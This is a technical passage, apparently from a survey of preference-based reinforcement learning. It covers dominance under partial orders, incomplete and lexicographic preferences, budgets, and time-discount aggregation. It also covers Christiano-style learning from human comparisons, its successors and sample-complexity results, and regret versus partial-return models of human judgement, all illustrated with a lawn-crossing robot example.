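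Drago and colleagues therefore say that one policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every compatible utility. When the ranking is total, one policy dominates another exactly when, for every n, it gives the n best trajectories at least as much combined probability as the other does. In the example, neither policy dominates, because the second is more likely to produce the best trajectory and the first is more likely to produce one of the best two.

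For a partial order, the policy must pass this test under every total order that respects the preferences. Seven trajectories can have up to 5,040 such orders. A fast method seems to exist, although Drago and colleagues know of none and conjecture that the problem is computationally hard. In any of these orders, the n best trajectories form a set that contains every trajectory better than any of its members, and every such set comes first in some order. So it is enough to find the set on which the policy falls furthest behind its rival. This is the maximum closure problem, which network-flow algorithms solve in time polynomial in the number of trajectories.

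A policy is optimal in this framework if no other policy strictly dominates it. For the owner with no exchange rate, every policy is optimal, because PP, the mixed routes and LL are all incomparable and a policy can gain probability on one of them only by losing it on another. Yet she prefers LP for certain to a coin toss between PP and LL, since both options take three minutes on average and the toss does twice the expected damage. Her preference depends on the amounts of damage and time, which a ranking of trajectories leaves out.

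### Approximating the utilities with Markov rewards

Drago and colleagues also look for Markov rewards that come close to a compatible list of utilities. The rewards may depend on the step number as well as the latest observation and action. They choose the utilities and rewards together by solving an optimization problem, keeping each utility between 0 and 1 and in the right order. The problem is to minimize η, the sum of the squared differences between each trajectory's utilities and its total rewards. If η is zero, the rewards represent the ranking of trajectories exactly. In general, they prove that the loss from using the rewards is at most 2√(mη), where m is the number of utilities.

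Their measure of loss can miss serious failures. The same-route owner gives LL and PP a utility of 1 and the mixed routes 0. Under any reward of this kind, the totals for LL and PP have the same sum as those for LP and PL. The best fit therefore gives all four trajectories ½, and η is 1. Every policy then maximizes the reward, including one that produces LP. But the measure compares each policy the owner considers best with the closest policy that maximizes the reward. Since every policy does, the closest one is that same policy, and the measured loss is zero.

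A fit with zero error can also misrepresent the owner's preferences. For the owner with no exchange rate, the program can replace damage with the number of lawn crossings, because both rank the trajectories the same way. Crossings add up over steps, so the error is zero. But LP and the coin toss between PP and LL now have the same expected crossings and minutes, so the fit doesn't capture her preference for LP.

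### Whether preferences must be complete

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a rational agent may have incomplete preferences. They give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people, and conclude that a utility function can at best approximate what people want.

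These experiments do not show that the gaps are rational, since people depart from the other axioms too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also claim that rationality does not require an agent to maximize expected utility at all. In their view, designers can build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent locally but do not fit together into one utility function. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves questioned completeness. They also cite the economist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 against forcing a decision on someone who cannot choose.

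The usual argument for complete preferences is that gaps in them can leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose the owner with no exchange rate has set her robot to take LL by a path that is ten seconds quicker than usual. Someone offers to switch it to PP, and she agrees because PP is not worse. She then agrees to switch it from PP to ordinary LL for the same reason. Neither switch went against her preferences, but together they lost her ten seconds. If her preferences had been complete and transitive, at least one of the switches would have gone against them.

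A common reply is that she can refuse any option that is worse than one she has already given up. She would then turn down ordinary LL because she once had the quicker version. Her preferences still have gaps, but her choices now depend on past offers as well as her current options.

The problem can also arise without anyone making offers. Suppose the grass recovers overnight, and the robot takes LL one day and PP the next. Each choice is acceptable on its own, but together they do four units of damage in six minutes. Taking LP on both days would have done only two in the same time. A fixed exchange rate prevents this, because no rate makes LL and PP both best. The owner can also prevent it without an exchange rate, by choosing a single policy for both days and comparing the totals.

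These arguments give the owner a reason to plan ahead or keep track of past choices, but they do not show that she must fill the gaps. An exchange rate is the simpler solution, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that reward and utility functions are useful partly because they are compact. In favour of leaving the gaps, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system with several utilities can recognize when a choice is hard.

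### Strict priorities

The damage-first owner has no gaps in her preferences, which violate only continuity. In such cases, a lexicographic list of utilities replaces the single utility. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that, with finitely many outcomes, some such list represents a preference relation if and only if the relation is a total preorder that satisfies independence. To compare two distributions, we compare their expected values for the first utility, move to the second only if those are tied, and so on, as when ordering words in a dictionary.

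For the damage-first owner, the list is (−damage, −minutes). We can rescale each utility and add any multiple of an earlier utility to a later one without changing the preferences. For instance, we can add ten minutes per unit of damage to the second utility, because that utility matters only when expected damage is equal.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* extends Hausner's theorem to sequences of events. If past events never change which of two futures is better, the list of utilities has the form

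u(t·h) = r(t) + Γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is a list of rewards and Γ(t) is a matrix that takes the place of the discount. Its diagonal entries are positive, and entries below the diagonal let higher-priority utilities feed into lower-priority ones. Γ(t) may also be zero, in which case t ends the task. For the damage-first owner,

u(L·h) = (−1, −1) + (3u₁(h), u₂(h))
u(P·h) = (0, −2) + (u₁(h), u₂(h)).

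Applying the first line twice gives (−4, −2) for LL, as it should.

The theorem doesn't determine how many utilities a designer needs. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* therefore adds an axiom, Safety First, under which two are enough. Under this axiom, one unsafe outcome is so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe option. The owner who found any chance of a broken sprinkler unacceptable had a similar view, but her preferences violated independence as well as continuity. If independence also holds, and continuity holds among safe options, the agent must first minimize the probability of the unsafe outcome and then, among equally safe options, maximize expected utility.

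The lexicographic rule improves on hers when frost might break the sprinkler whatever the robot does. In that case her rule gives no weight to speed, while the lexicographic rule ranks the faster of two equally risky routes higher. But Safety First treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad, so once the sprinkler is broken, the robot again has no reason to hurry. The earlier ordering, by the chance of breakage and then by time, avoids this problem.

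For lexicographic goals, as for ordinary rewards, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state. This holds under a condition like the usual requirement that discounts be below 1.

The drawback of strict priorities is that lower ones matter only when the higher ones are exactly tied. If two routes differ by one in a billion in their chance of breaking the sprinkler, the robot takes the safer one, even if it takes an hour longer. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* accepts that such goals suit only aims that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. Some algorithms instead allow each objective a little slack. But if small differences counted as ties whenever two options were compared, preferences would no longer be transitive, as with the cups of coffee.

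### Budgets

Designers often prefer to limit one quantity and maximize another. Suppose an owner sets a limit of two units of expected damage and wants the fastest option within it. She prefers any option within the limit to any option over it, and among options over the limit, she prefers those with less expected damage.

Bowling and colleagues use an example with four histories to show that constrained objectives can violate both independence and continuity. The lawn's four trajectories can show the same thing. LP does one unit of damage and LL does four, so this owner prefers LP to LL. Now mix each half and half with PP:

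| Option | Expected damage | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|
| LP or PP | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| LL or PP | 2 | 3 |

Both mixtures are within the budget, and the one with LL is faster, so the preference has reversed. This violates independence and even consistency.

Her preferences violate continuity. She ranks LP above PP and PP above LL, so continuity requires some gamble between LP and LL to be exactly as good as PP. If the chance of LL is at most 1/3, the gamble is within the budget and takes at most three minutes, so it beats PP. If the chance is any higher, the gamble exceeds the budget and loses to PP.

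The gamble with a chance of exactly 1/3 is also her best option, averaging 2 minutes and 40 seconds. The best deterministic choice, LP, takes three minutes, so her robot has to randomize, unlike one that follows a reward or lexicographic utilities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* notes that the best policy under a budget may also depend on where the agent starts.

### Combining aims that discount time differently

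Even if a designer has an exchange rate between two aims, adding their rewards together can fail when the aims discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023) shows this in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*.

In Pitis's example, a person chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and play has a discount of 0.5, so future play counts for little. A day of work is worth 0.3 and work has a discount of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives these values:

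| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same values, so they play again. By repeating this every day, the person ends up following the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no choice of Markov reward avoids the problem in general. He assumes that each aim and the combination satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that two prospects that are equally good by every aim are equally good by the combination. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ with fixed weights, plus a constant. Pitis also assumes dynamic consistency, which requires today's preferences about tomorrow's actions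 to match tomorrow's preferences.

If two plans are equally good for the first aim but differ by Δ for the second, their combined values differ by w₂Δ. If both plans start a day later, the second aim's discount shrinks this difference to w₂γ₂Δ. If the combination has a Markov reward with discount γ, the difference must also equal γw₂Δ, so γ must equal γ₂. The same argument with two plans that differ in value only for the first aim implies that γ must equal γ₁. A Markov reward is therefore impossible unless the discounts are the same or one aim has no weight.

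The solution is to let the weights depend on the history, multiplying each aim's weight by its own discount after every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing one more day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the person now keeps to the plan. The agent has to remember only one extra number per aim. When the discounts are constant, as here, a count of the days is enough, so the reward becomes Markov once the observation includes the date.

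The solution also lets the first day's preferences determine the whole future, which is awkward if the person's preferences later change. Pitis proposes a compromise, historical discounting, which gives up some dynamic consistency by letting the weights gradually return to current preferences. He tests it on a person who comes to value playing every tenth day. With one setting, the person plays once, works for 23 days, and then plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this is worth 3.163, only slightly less than the 3.200 for playing once and working forever.

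### Learning from four kinds of answer

These methods start from known preferences or aims, but in their 2026 paper, Drago and colleagues try to learn several utilities from a person's answers. The person compares two trajectories and says that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Existing methods usually discard a pair when the person cannot choose, but Drago and colleagues keep it because it shows where the person's aims conflict.

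They extend the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one item is the logistic function of the difference between the two items' scores. Let δᵢ be the first trajectory's utility for aim i minus the second's. Let S be the sum of these differences, and let D be the square root of the sum of their squared deviations from their mean. Each answer then has a score:

- S/2 for "the first is better";
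- −S/2 for "the second is better";
- a for "equally good";
- κD + b for "incomparable".

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The constants a and b reflect how readily the person gives the last two answers, and κ reflects how sensitive the person is to conflict. D is large when one aim strongly favours the first trajectory and another strongly favours the second.

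Suppose the owner compares LL with PP, and the utilities are the negatives of damage and minutes. The differences are −4 and 2, so S is −2 and D is about 4.24. With a = ½, b = 0 and κ = ½, she answers "incomparable" with probability 0.64, "PP is better" with 0.21, "equally good" with 0.13 and "LL is better" with 0.03. When she compares LP with PL, both differences are zero and "equally good" is the most likely answer.

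The model makes "PP is better" about seven times as likely as "LL is better" because it adds the two utilities. It therefore contains an exchange rate of one minute per unit of damage, even though this owner has no such rate. Rescaling the utilities would change the rate but not remove it.

Using several aims also makes learning harder. With one aim, the loss that the learning algorithm minimizes is convex in the differences in utility. If utilities are also linear in known features, as Drago and colleagues assume, an algorithm that steadily reduces the loss reaches the best fit. For two or more aims, they prove that no model with sensible behaviour in extreme cases has a convex loss. Roughly, the loss for an "incomparable" answer is high when two trajectories are nearly equal and low when the aims conflict strongly in either direction, so the algorithm may settle on a poor fit. Drago and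 colleagues bound the resulting error in the predicted answers. One part of the bound shrinks as the data grow, but the other is proportional to how often the person answers "incomparable" and does not shrink. For two aims, they also give a slower procedure that finds the best fit.

With enough varied comparisons, the answers determine the sum of the utilities, but even unlimited answers do not fully determine the individual utilities. With two aims, the designer cannot tell which utility belongs to which aim, and can tell how strongly the aims conflict only if κ is known. With three or more aims, infinitely many sets of utilities predict the same answers.

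This matters less than it might seem when there are two aims. If a policy maximizes some weighted average of the two learned utilities, no other policy is better for both of the person's real aims, though the method may miss some available trade-offs. With three aims, the guarantee that no other policy is better for all of them holds when the weights are close to equal, but only approximately for other weights.

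The designer must also know in advance how many aims there are. The model treats every "incomparable" answer as a conflict between aims, but a person may also give that answer because the question is unclear or the recordings leave something out.

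## Learning a reward from compared trajectory segments

Drago and colleagues' model for learning several utilities extends an older method that learns a single reward. A person watches pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair, a program fits a reward to these choices, and the agent trains on that reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard version. Earlier researchers had also learned from comparisons, but on much simpler tasks and often with hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks, which let them train simulated robots with many joints and agents that play video games from the screen image.

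### The loop

The method uses one neural network for the policy and another for the reward r̂(o, a), which gives a number to each observation and action. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total predicted reward.
2. The program cuts pairs of segments from the agent's trajectories and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. The person answers that one is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them.
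3. The program fits r̂ to the answers collected so far.

As the reward improves, the agent changes its behaviour, and the next clips show the new behaviour.

The third process relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Let R(A) be the sum of r̂ over the steps of segment A. The model assumes that the person prefers A to B with probability

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)],

which is the logistic function of R(A) − R(B). Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

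Suppose the lawn robot's reward is −1 for each lawn crossing and 0 for each pavement trip. The total reward is then 0 for PP, −1 for PL and −2 for LL. PP is preferred to LL with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 and to PL with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73.

To fit the reward, the program minimizes the loss

−Σ [μ ln P(A ≻ B) + (1 − μ) ln P(B ≻ A)]

over all the answers. Here μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if she chose B and ½ if she found them equally good. The program discards pairs that she couldn't compare. With the reward above, an owner who picks PP over LL adds −ln 0.88 = 0.13 to the loss. If she picked LL, she would add 2.13.

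If the owner never makes a mistake, multiplying all the rewards by a number above 1 always lowers the loss, so the rewards have no best size. Christiano and colleagues therefore penalized large network weights and rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed spread. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is far better. Under this assumption, the owner prefers PP to LL with probability 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05 = 0.84, and no probability can exceed 0.95.

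To choose the pairs, they trained three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the answers. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those for which the networks' predictions differed most.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure the results. They also removed other clues by blacking out the score on the Atari screen and by keeping episodes running when a robot fell over, since an agent could otherwise learn from the ending alone that falling is bad.

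| Task | Human comparisons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Usually slightly less effective than error-free simulated answers |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Flips, lands upright and repeats |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Moves forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | about 1,300 | Stays level for much of the time |

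Christiano and colleagues also ran the method with simulated answers that always favoured the segment with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 simulated answers nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, and those trained with 1,400 did slightly better than them. They suggest that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, so the agent received useful feedback sooner. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot, where human answers did better because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

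The Atari results varied more. With 3,300 simulated answers, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider. On Breakout they scored 20, or 50 with enough answers, which was still below ordinary reinforcement learning. With human answers, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, the agent did better with human answers than with the true reward. The game rewards overtaking, which an agent rarely manages by random exploration, whereas people also gave credit for getting closer. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

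The backflip had no existing reward, and it would be hard to write one. Christiano and colleagues answered the 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour. Because the task has no score, they offered videos as evidence.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports the effects of removing parts of the method. When all the answers were collected at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies, because the early answers covered only part of what the game rewards. Single frames were much less informative than clips. Choosing pairs by disagreement did not reliably help, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random.

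People took about five hours to compare 5,000 pairs of trajectory segments. Their labour would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in one Atari experiment. They judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did.

### How later systems differ

These experiments are nearly a decade old. Their best-known successors train language models, and people compare pieces of text instead of clips. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem can be correct in the way a factual answer can, so developers rely on people's preferences. A reward model then turns each text into a single number. Lambert warns that this leaves out influences on people's answers. For example, someone's preferences may shift as she labels many examples in a row, but the model treats her answers as independent.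 Some newer methods skip the reward and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

In robotics, many researchers have kept the Bradley–Terry loss and tried to reduce the number of human answers. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes several approaches. One is to have large pretrained models answer the comparisons, which takes less human time, but the answers can be inconsistent or not match what people want. Another is to train a reward model on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. An early version needed thousands of answers for each of about ten tasks, and hundreds or thousands more for the new one.

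Their own method uses no human answers on the new task. It first uses comparisons from earlier tasks to learn a common way to describe how two trajectories differ. It then matches pairs of trajectories on the new task with similar pairs from the earlier tasks, copies over the answers, and gives less weight to doubtful matches. They report that it does at least as well as methods trained on human answers for the new task. The method relies on people wanting similar things across tasks, such as efficient movement and steady handling of objects. If the lawn robot had learned from people who always liked the shortest route, it would cross the lawn, and its owner would have no chance to object during training.

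Other researchers still ask for answers but choose the questions more carefully. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) prioritises pairs of segments that have a high predicted reward and about which the reward model is uncertain. This directs questions towards behaviour the agent may use, whereas selecting by uncertainty alone can produce two bad segments. The method ranks candidate pairs from everything the agent has recorded instead of from a small random batch. The agent also plans with a learned model of its environment, and while answers are still available it favours actions whose results are uncertain.

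They tested this on ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and so on:

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1% |
| UBP2 without its query selection | 69.3% |
| The same planner without query selection or any bonus for uncertainty | 62.6% |
| Meta-Reward-Net, an earlier method | 61.6% |
| RUNE, an earlier method | 60.8% |

These figures average success over all of training, so they depend on how quickly the agent learns as well as the level it reaches. Removing query selection lowered average success more than removing any other single component, though removing the bonus for uncertainty about the environment lowered it almost as much. Performance still varied widely, from 98 per cent at closing a door to 30 per cent at using a hammer. Nabail and colleagues simulated all the answers from the true reward. A person might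 find the selected questions harder to answer than random ones, because two promising segments can be difficult to tell apart.

### When the reward leaves out the history

All these ways of choosing questions assume that some reward of the chosen form fits the answers. As proved above, no Markov reward represents the same-route owner's preferences, so we next consider what reward the Bradley–Terry fit produces from her answers.

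Suppose she compares every pair of the four trajectories, and the program fits r(L) and r(P). Let d = r(L) − r(P), and let σ be the logistic function. She prefers LL to both mixed routes, and the model gives each of these answers probability σ(d). She also prefers PP to both mixed routes, and the model gives each of those answers probability 1 − σ(d). The average loss over the four answers is

−½ [ln σ(d) + ln(1 − σ(d))].

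This is smallest when σ(d) = ½, so the best fit gives L and P equal rewards. Every comparison then has probability 0.5, and the average loss is ln 2, about 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. The loss on her two ties, between LL and PP and between LP and PL, is also lowest at this point and also equals ln 2.

A loss stuck at 0.69 is a warning, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the same-route owner and someone with no preferences who answered at random would both produce it. Asking the same questions again would distinguish them, since only the owner would consistently repeat her answers.

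The warning is weaker if the data are unbalanced. Suppose the robot mostly crosses the lawn early in training, so that three quarters of the strict preferences favour LL over a mixed route and one quarter favour PP. The best fit is d = ln 3, about 1.1, with an average loss of 0.56. The robot learns to take LL, which pleases its owner, and the designer has little reason to suspect a problem. But the learned reward ranks PP last, although the owner likes it as much as LL.

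Asking the owner about the pairs on which reward networks disagree doesn't solve this either. If one network assigns a higher reward to the lawn and another to the pavement, they disagree most about LL and PP. The owner replies that these are equally good, which pulls r(L) and r(P) together until the networks agree, although both are wrong about her preferences.

The 2017 instructions would have made her goal even harder to express. Under them, people were to judge only what they saw in the clip, not how the agent had got into its situation. If each clip showed one trip, she would have had no way to reward a repeat. Christiano and colleagues did allow for some history. Their Atari reward was computed from four consecutive frames, and they suggested that a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, could handle rewards that depend on everything observed so far.

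*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) tracks the history with a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them as events occur. The learned reward depends on the automaton's state as well as on the environment's state and the action. For the lawn, the automaton only has to record the last route, which served as a feature above. The reward of 1 for a repeat and 0 otherwise gives each of the owner's four strict preferences probability 0.73, and their average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. A reward of 3 for a repeat lowers the loss to 0.05.

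Alinejad and colleagues also use the automaton in place of a person to produce the preferences. In one version, a trajectory's score depends mainly on how many subgoals the agent completed in the right order, and then on its distance from the next one. The program prefers the trajectory with the higher score and uses only the order of the scores. It then fits the reward with a different loss. If A is preferred to B, the loss is

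max(0, m − [R(A) − R(B)]),

which is zero once A's total reward is at least m higher. (These totals are discounted.)

They tested the method on six tasks with ordered subgoals. In one, the agent has to collect a key, a sword and a shield before it can defeat a dragon. They ran one version that learns the reward once and another that keeps updating it as the policy changes, and compared both with alternatives that included rewards written by hand and rewards taken directly from the automaton. On two of the four grid-based tasks, the updating version eventually learned most efficiently, and on the other two both versions were competitive with the alternatives. Both did better than all the alternatives on a task with a car in hilly terrain and a task with a warehouse robot.

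In these experiments the designer has to supply the automaton, so the method doesn't learn which parts of the history matter to someone. The same-route owner would first have to explain that the last route matters, and the designer could then write the reward of 1 for a repeat directly. The method is more useful for longer tasks, where the right order of events is easy to state but the rewards for each step are hard to choose.

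### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that, under certain conditions, an agent can learn from comparisons using existing algorithms for learning from rewards. They place a program between the person and the algorithm. It starts with a set of candidate rewards and works as follows:

1. It records one trajectory from a random policy as a reference.
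2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a new trajectory, the program checks how much better than the reference each remaining candidate rates it. If the candidates nearly agree, it returns one of their values without asking the person.
3. Otherwise, it has the person compare the trajectory with the reference many times. It converts the share of wins into a difference in reward and returns that.
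4. It discards candidates that fit the collected differences poorly.

For example, suppose the reference is PL and the owner prefers PP to it in 73 of 100 answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward of PP is higher than that of PL by ln(73/27), or about 1.

The agent then needs no more interactions with its environment than it would if it received the true reward. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of answers is at most proportional to

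d² / (α²g²).

Here d measures how complex the set of candidate rewards is, g is the reward error the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the function that turns differences in reward into probabilities. The number of questions the person must answer doesn't depend on how many interactions the algorithm needs, whereas asking about every trajectory would make the person's work grow with the length of training. Learning the whole reward beforehand, as Ouyang and colleagues did for language models in 2022, requires a good set of trajectories from the start, and finding one can be as hard as the original problem.

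The guarantee requires the hidden reward to be among the candidates. It also requires that the chance of each answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, through a known function whose slope never falls below some positive number. The hidden reward can be defined on single steps or whole trajectories. The guarantee therefore covers the same-route owner if the candidates include her trajectory reward and the algorithm can learn from one number at the end of each trajectory. It does not cover the damage-first owner, because no utility represents her preferences.

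Wang and colleagues show that the conditions on the function are necessary in general. If people never make mistakes, the function jumps from 0 to 1 and their answers reveal only the order of the trajectories. As the earlier examples showed, that order doesn't determine how to rank policies that produce the trajectories with different probabilities, so the answers may not be enough to identify the best policy. Occasional mistakes help because people make more of them when two options are close, so the error rate shows how large the difference is.

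This is also a problem for a guarantee that Alinejad and colleagues prove for the automaton method. They show that the learned policy is nearly optimal if the learned total rewards are close to the true ones on most trajectories. But the automaton's preferences only rank trajectories, so a reward can fit every preference without meeting this condition.

The mistakes are informative only if the designer knows how their frequency depends on the difference in reward. Suppose an owner prefers PP to LP 73 per cent of the time, LP to LL 95 per cent of the time and PP to LL 98 per cent of the time. Under the logistic function, the rewards are about 0 for PP, −1 for LP and −4 for LL. Under another increasing function, which gives 0.73, 0.95 and 0.98 for differences of 1, 2 and 3, LP is still worth −1 but LL is worth −3. A gamble that gives LL with probability 0.3 and PP otherwise is then worth −1.2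 under the logistic function, which is worse than LP, and −0.9 under the other function, which is better than LP.

The slope condition holds for the logistic function as long as rewards are bounded, but long trajectories can require a very large number of comparisons. If ten steps are each worth between 0 and 1, two totals can differ by 10. The slope there is about 0.000045, which makes 1/α² nearly 500 million. When one trajectory is far better than another, people almost always choose it, so their answers give little information about how much better it is. Single steps require far fewer comparisons because their rewards differ by at most 1, where the slope is still about 0.2. But someone who cares about the whole trajectory may have no opinion about a single step.

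The procedure also assumes that repeated answers to the same question are independent. If an owner remembers her first answer and repeats it a hundred times, she gives no more information than one answer would, but the program would estimate that the difference in reward between the two segments is as large as its limits allow. Asking a hundred different people would solve this only if they all had the same hidden reward.

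### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Wang and colleagues let the agent explore and ask new questions, but often the designer has only recordings and answers collected earlier. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies this case. A single fixed policy produces pairs of complete trajectories, and each pair comes with one answer that follows the Bradley–Terry model. The hidden reward for each step is between 0 and 1, and the goal is to maximize the expected sum of these rewards.

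The algorithm fits a reward and estimates of future reward at the same time. Among estimates that fit the data well, it favours those under which the current policy looks worst compared with the recorded behaviour. It then improves the policy according to these estimates and repeats. This pessimism prevents a policy from looking good merely because the data contain no evidence against it.

Ren and Xie prove that the algorithm comes within ε of the best policy with a number of comparisons roughly proportional to

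H⁴C / ε²,

where H is the number of steps and C measures how well the data cover the best policy. For each step, state and action, they divide the probability that the best policy reaches it by the probability that the recording policy does. C is the largest of these ratios. If the best lawn policy is PP and the recorded robot tossed a coin before each trip, C is 2. If the recorded robot never took the pavement on the second trip, C is infinite and the guarantee is empty. The result also assumes that the candidate rewards include the true one and that the candidate value estimates are rich enough. Further constants depend on the comparison model over the range of possible totals, so the cost may grow with H faster than H⁴ suggests.

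Some of this requirement comes from judging whole trajectories. Ren and Xie prove a worst-case lower bound of H⁴/ε² for data in which each trajectory has a noisy total score instead of a comparison. Their example has only two actions and no randomness in the environment. With a separate reward for every step, the known lower bound is H³/ε². The extra factor of H in their example arises because a single score doesn't show which steps earned it.

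Learning can become much harder when the step rewards don't simply add up. Ren and Xie also consider goals where a trajectory succeeds only if every step does, and the data record only whether the trajectory succeeded. Suppose, for example, that a combination lock opens only after one correct sequence of 20 left or right turns. In random data, half of the recorded turns at each position are correct, so C is only 2. But about one attempt in a million opens the lock, and the failures show almost nothing about which turns were right. Ren and Xie prove that the number of trajectories needed can grow in proportion to 2ᴴ. Comparisons that depend only on whether each trajectory succeeded would not help, because they contain no more information than the two outcomes. For some other ways of combining the step rewards, Ren and Xie prove that a number of scored trajectories polynomial in H is enough.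 Their proof requires, roughly, that the final score and the algorithm's estimates of future reward both still reflect differences between the step rewards.

Their result for comparisons does not cover the same-route owner if the state is only the latest observation, because her reward is then not a sum over steps. Adding the last route to the state, as the automaton did, makes her reward such a sum. Even then, the guarantee holds only if her answers depend on the difference between total rewards rather than, for example, on how far the robot's choices fell short of the best available.

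## Whether people compare total reward or regret

The standard Bradley–Terry method assumes that people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards, or partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that this describes people badly, and propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best ones available.

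### Two ways to judge a segment

Let V*(s) be the expected total reward from state s onwards if the agent acts as well as possible. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected total if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The regret of taking a in s is

V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

which is zero for a best action and positive for any other. A segment's regret is the sum over its steps. Under the regret model, a person prefers A to B with a probability equal to the logistic function of regret(B) − regret(A).

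In Knox and colleagues' main example, an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. One two-step segment moves toward the goal, and another moves away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model gives each an even chance of being preferred. Each step away adds two points of regret, one for the step and one for undoing it, so the segments' regrets are 0 and 4. Under the regret model, a person picks the first segment with probability 0.98. Partial return also fails to distinguish between segments from the middle of games like chess, where there is no reward until the end.

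If the environment involves no chance, the regret of a segment from s to s′ with total reward R is

V*(s) − [R + V*(s′)].

Regret depends on the rewards in a clip and also on how good the situation was at its start and end. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second includes a penalty, but the second has the lower regret.

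In a deterministic environment, the two models agree about complete trajectories with the same start, because V*(s) is the same for both trajectories and V*(s′) is zero. Preferences between the four lawn trajectories therefore can't distinguish the models, but preferences between shorter clips can. Suppose the same-route owner gives a reward of 1 for repeating the last route and 0 otherwise. One clip shows a first trip, and another shows a second trip that repeats the first. Under partial return, she prefers the second clip with probability 0.73, but under regret she has no preference, because the robot couldn't have done better in either clip.

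When chance is involved, regret depends on the decision, not its result. Suppose the robot has one trip left. It loses one point per minute and five points if it breaks the sprinkler, which happens on 10 per cent of crossings. Crossing loses 1.5 points on average and taking the pavement loses 2, so taking the pavement has a regret of 0.5. If the owner compares a crossing that broke the sprinkler with a pavement trip, she prefers the crossing with probability 0.62 under regret and 0.02 under partial return.

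*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a third model, change in expected return, which scores a segment by R + V*(s′) − V*(s). This equals the negative of regret unless chance is involved, in which case a lucky outcome raises the score, so here the model agrees with partial return. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on how they are trained and asked.

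### What unlimited comparisons determine

Suppose a person compares every pair of segments of some length infinitely many times, choosing exactly as one of the models describes, and a program finds a reward and discount that fit the answers perfectly. Knox and colleagues call the model identifiable if the fitted reward and discount always have the same optimal policies as the true ones. They prove that the regret model is identifiable and the partial return model is not.

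The proof for regret relies on regret having a known minimum. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the optimal segments are the ones that no other segment ranks above. The fitted reward reproduces people's answers, so it has the same top-ranked segments. Together, these segments contain exactly the optimal actions in each state, which determine the optimal policies. The proof uses only the order of the segments, so it works whether or not people make mistakes.

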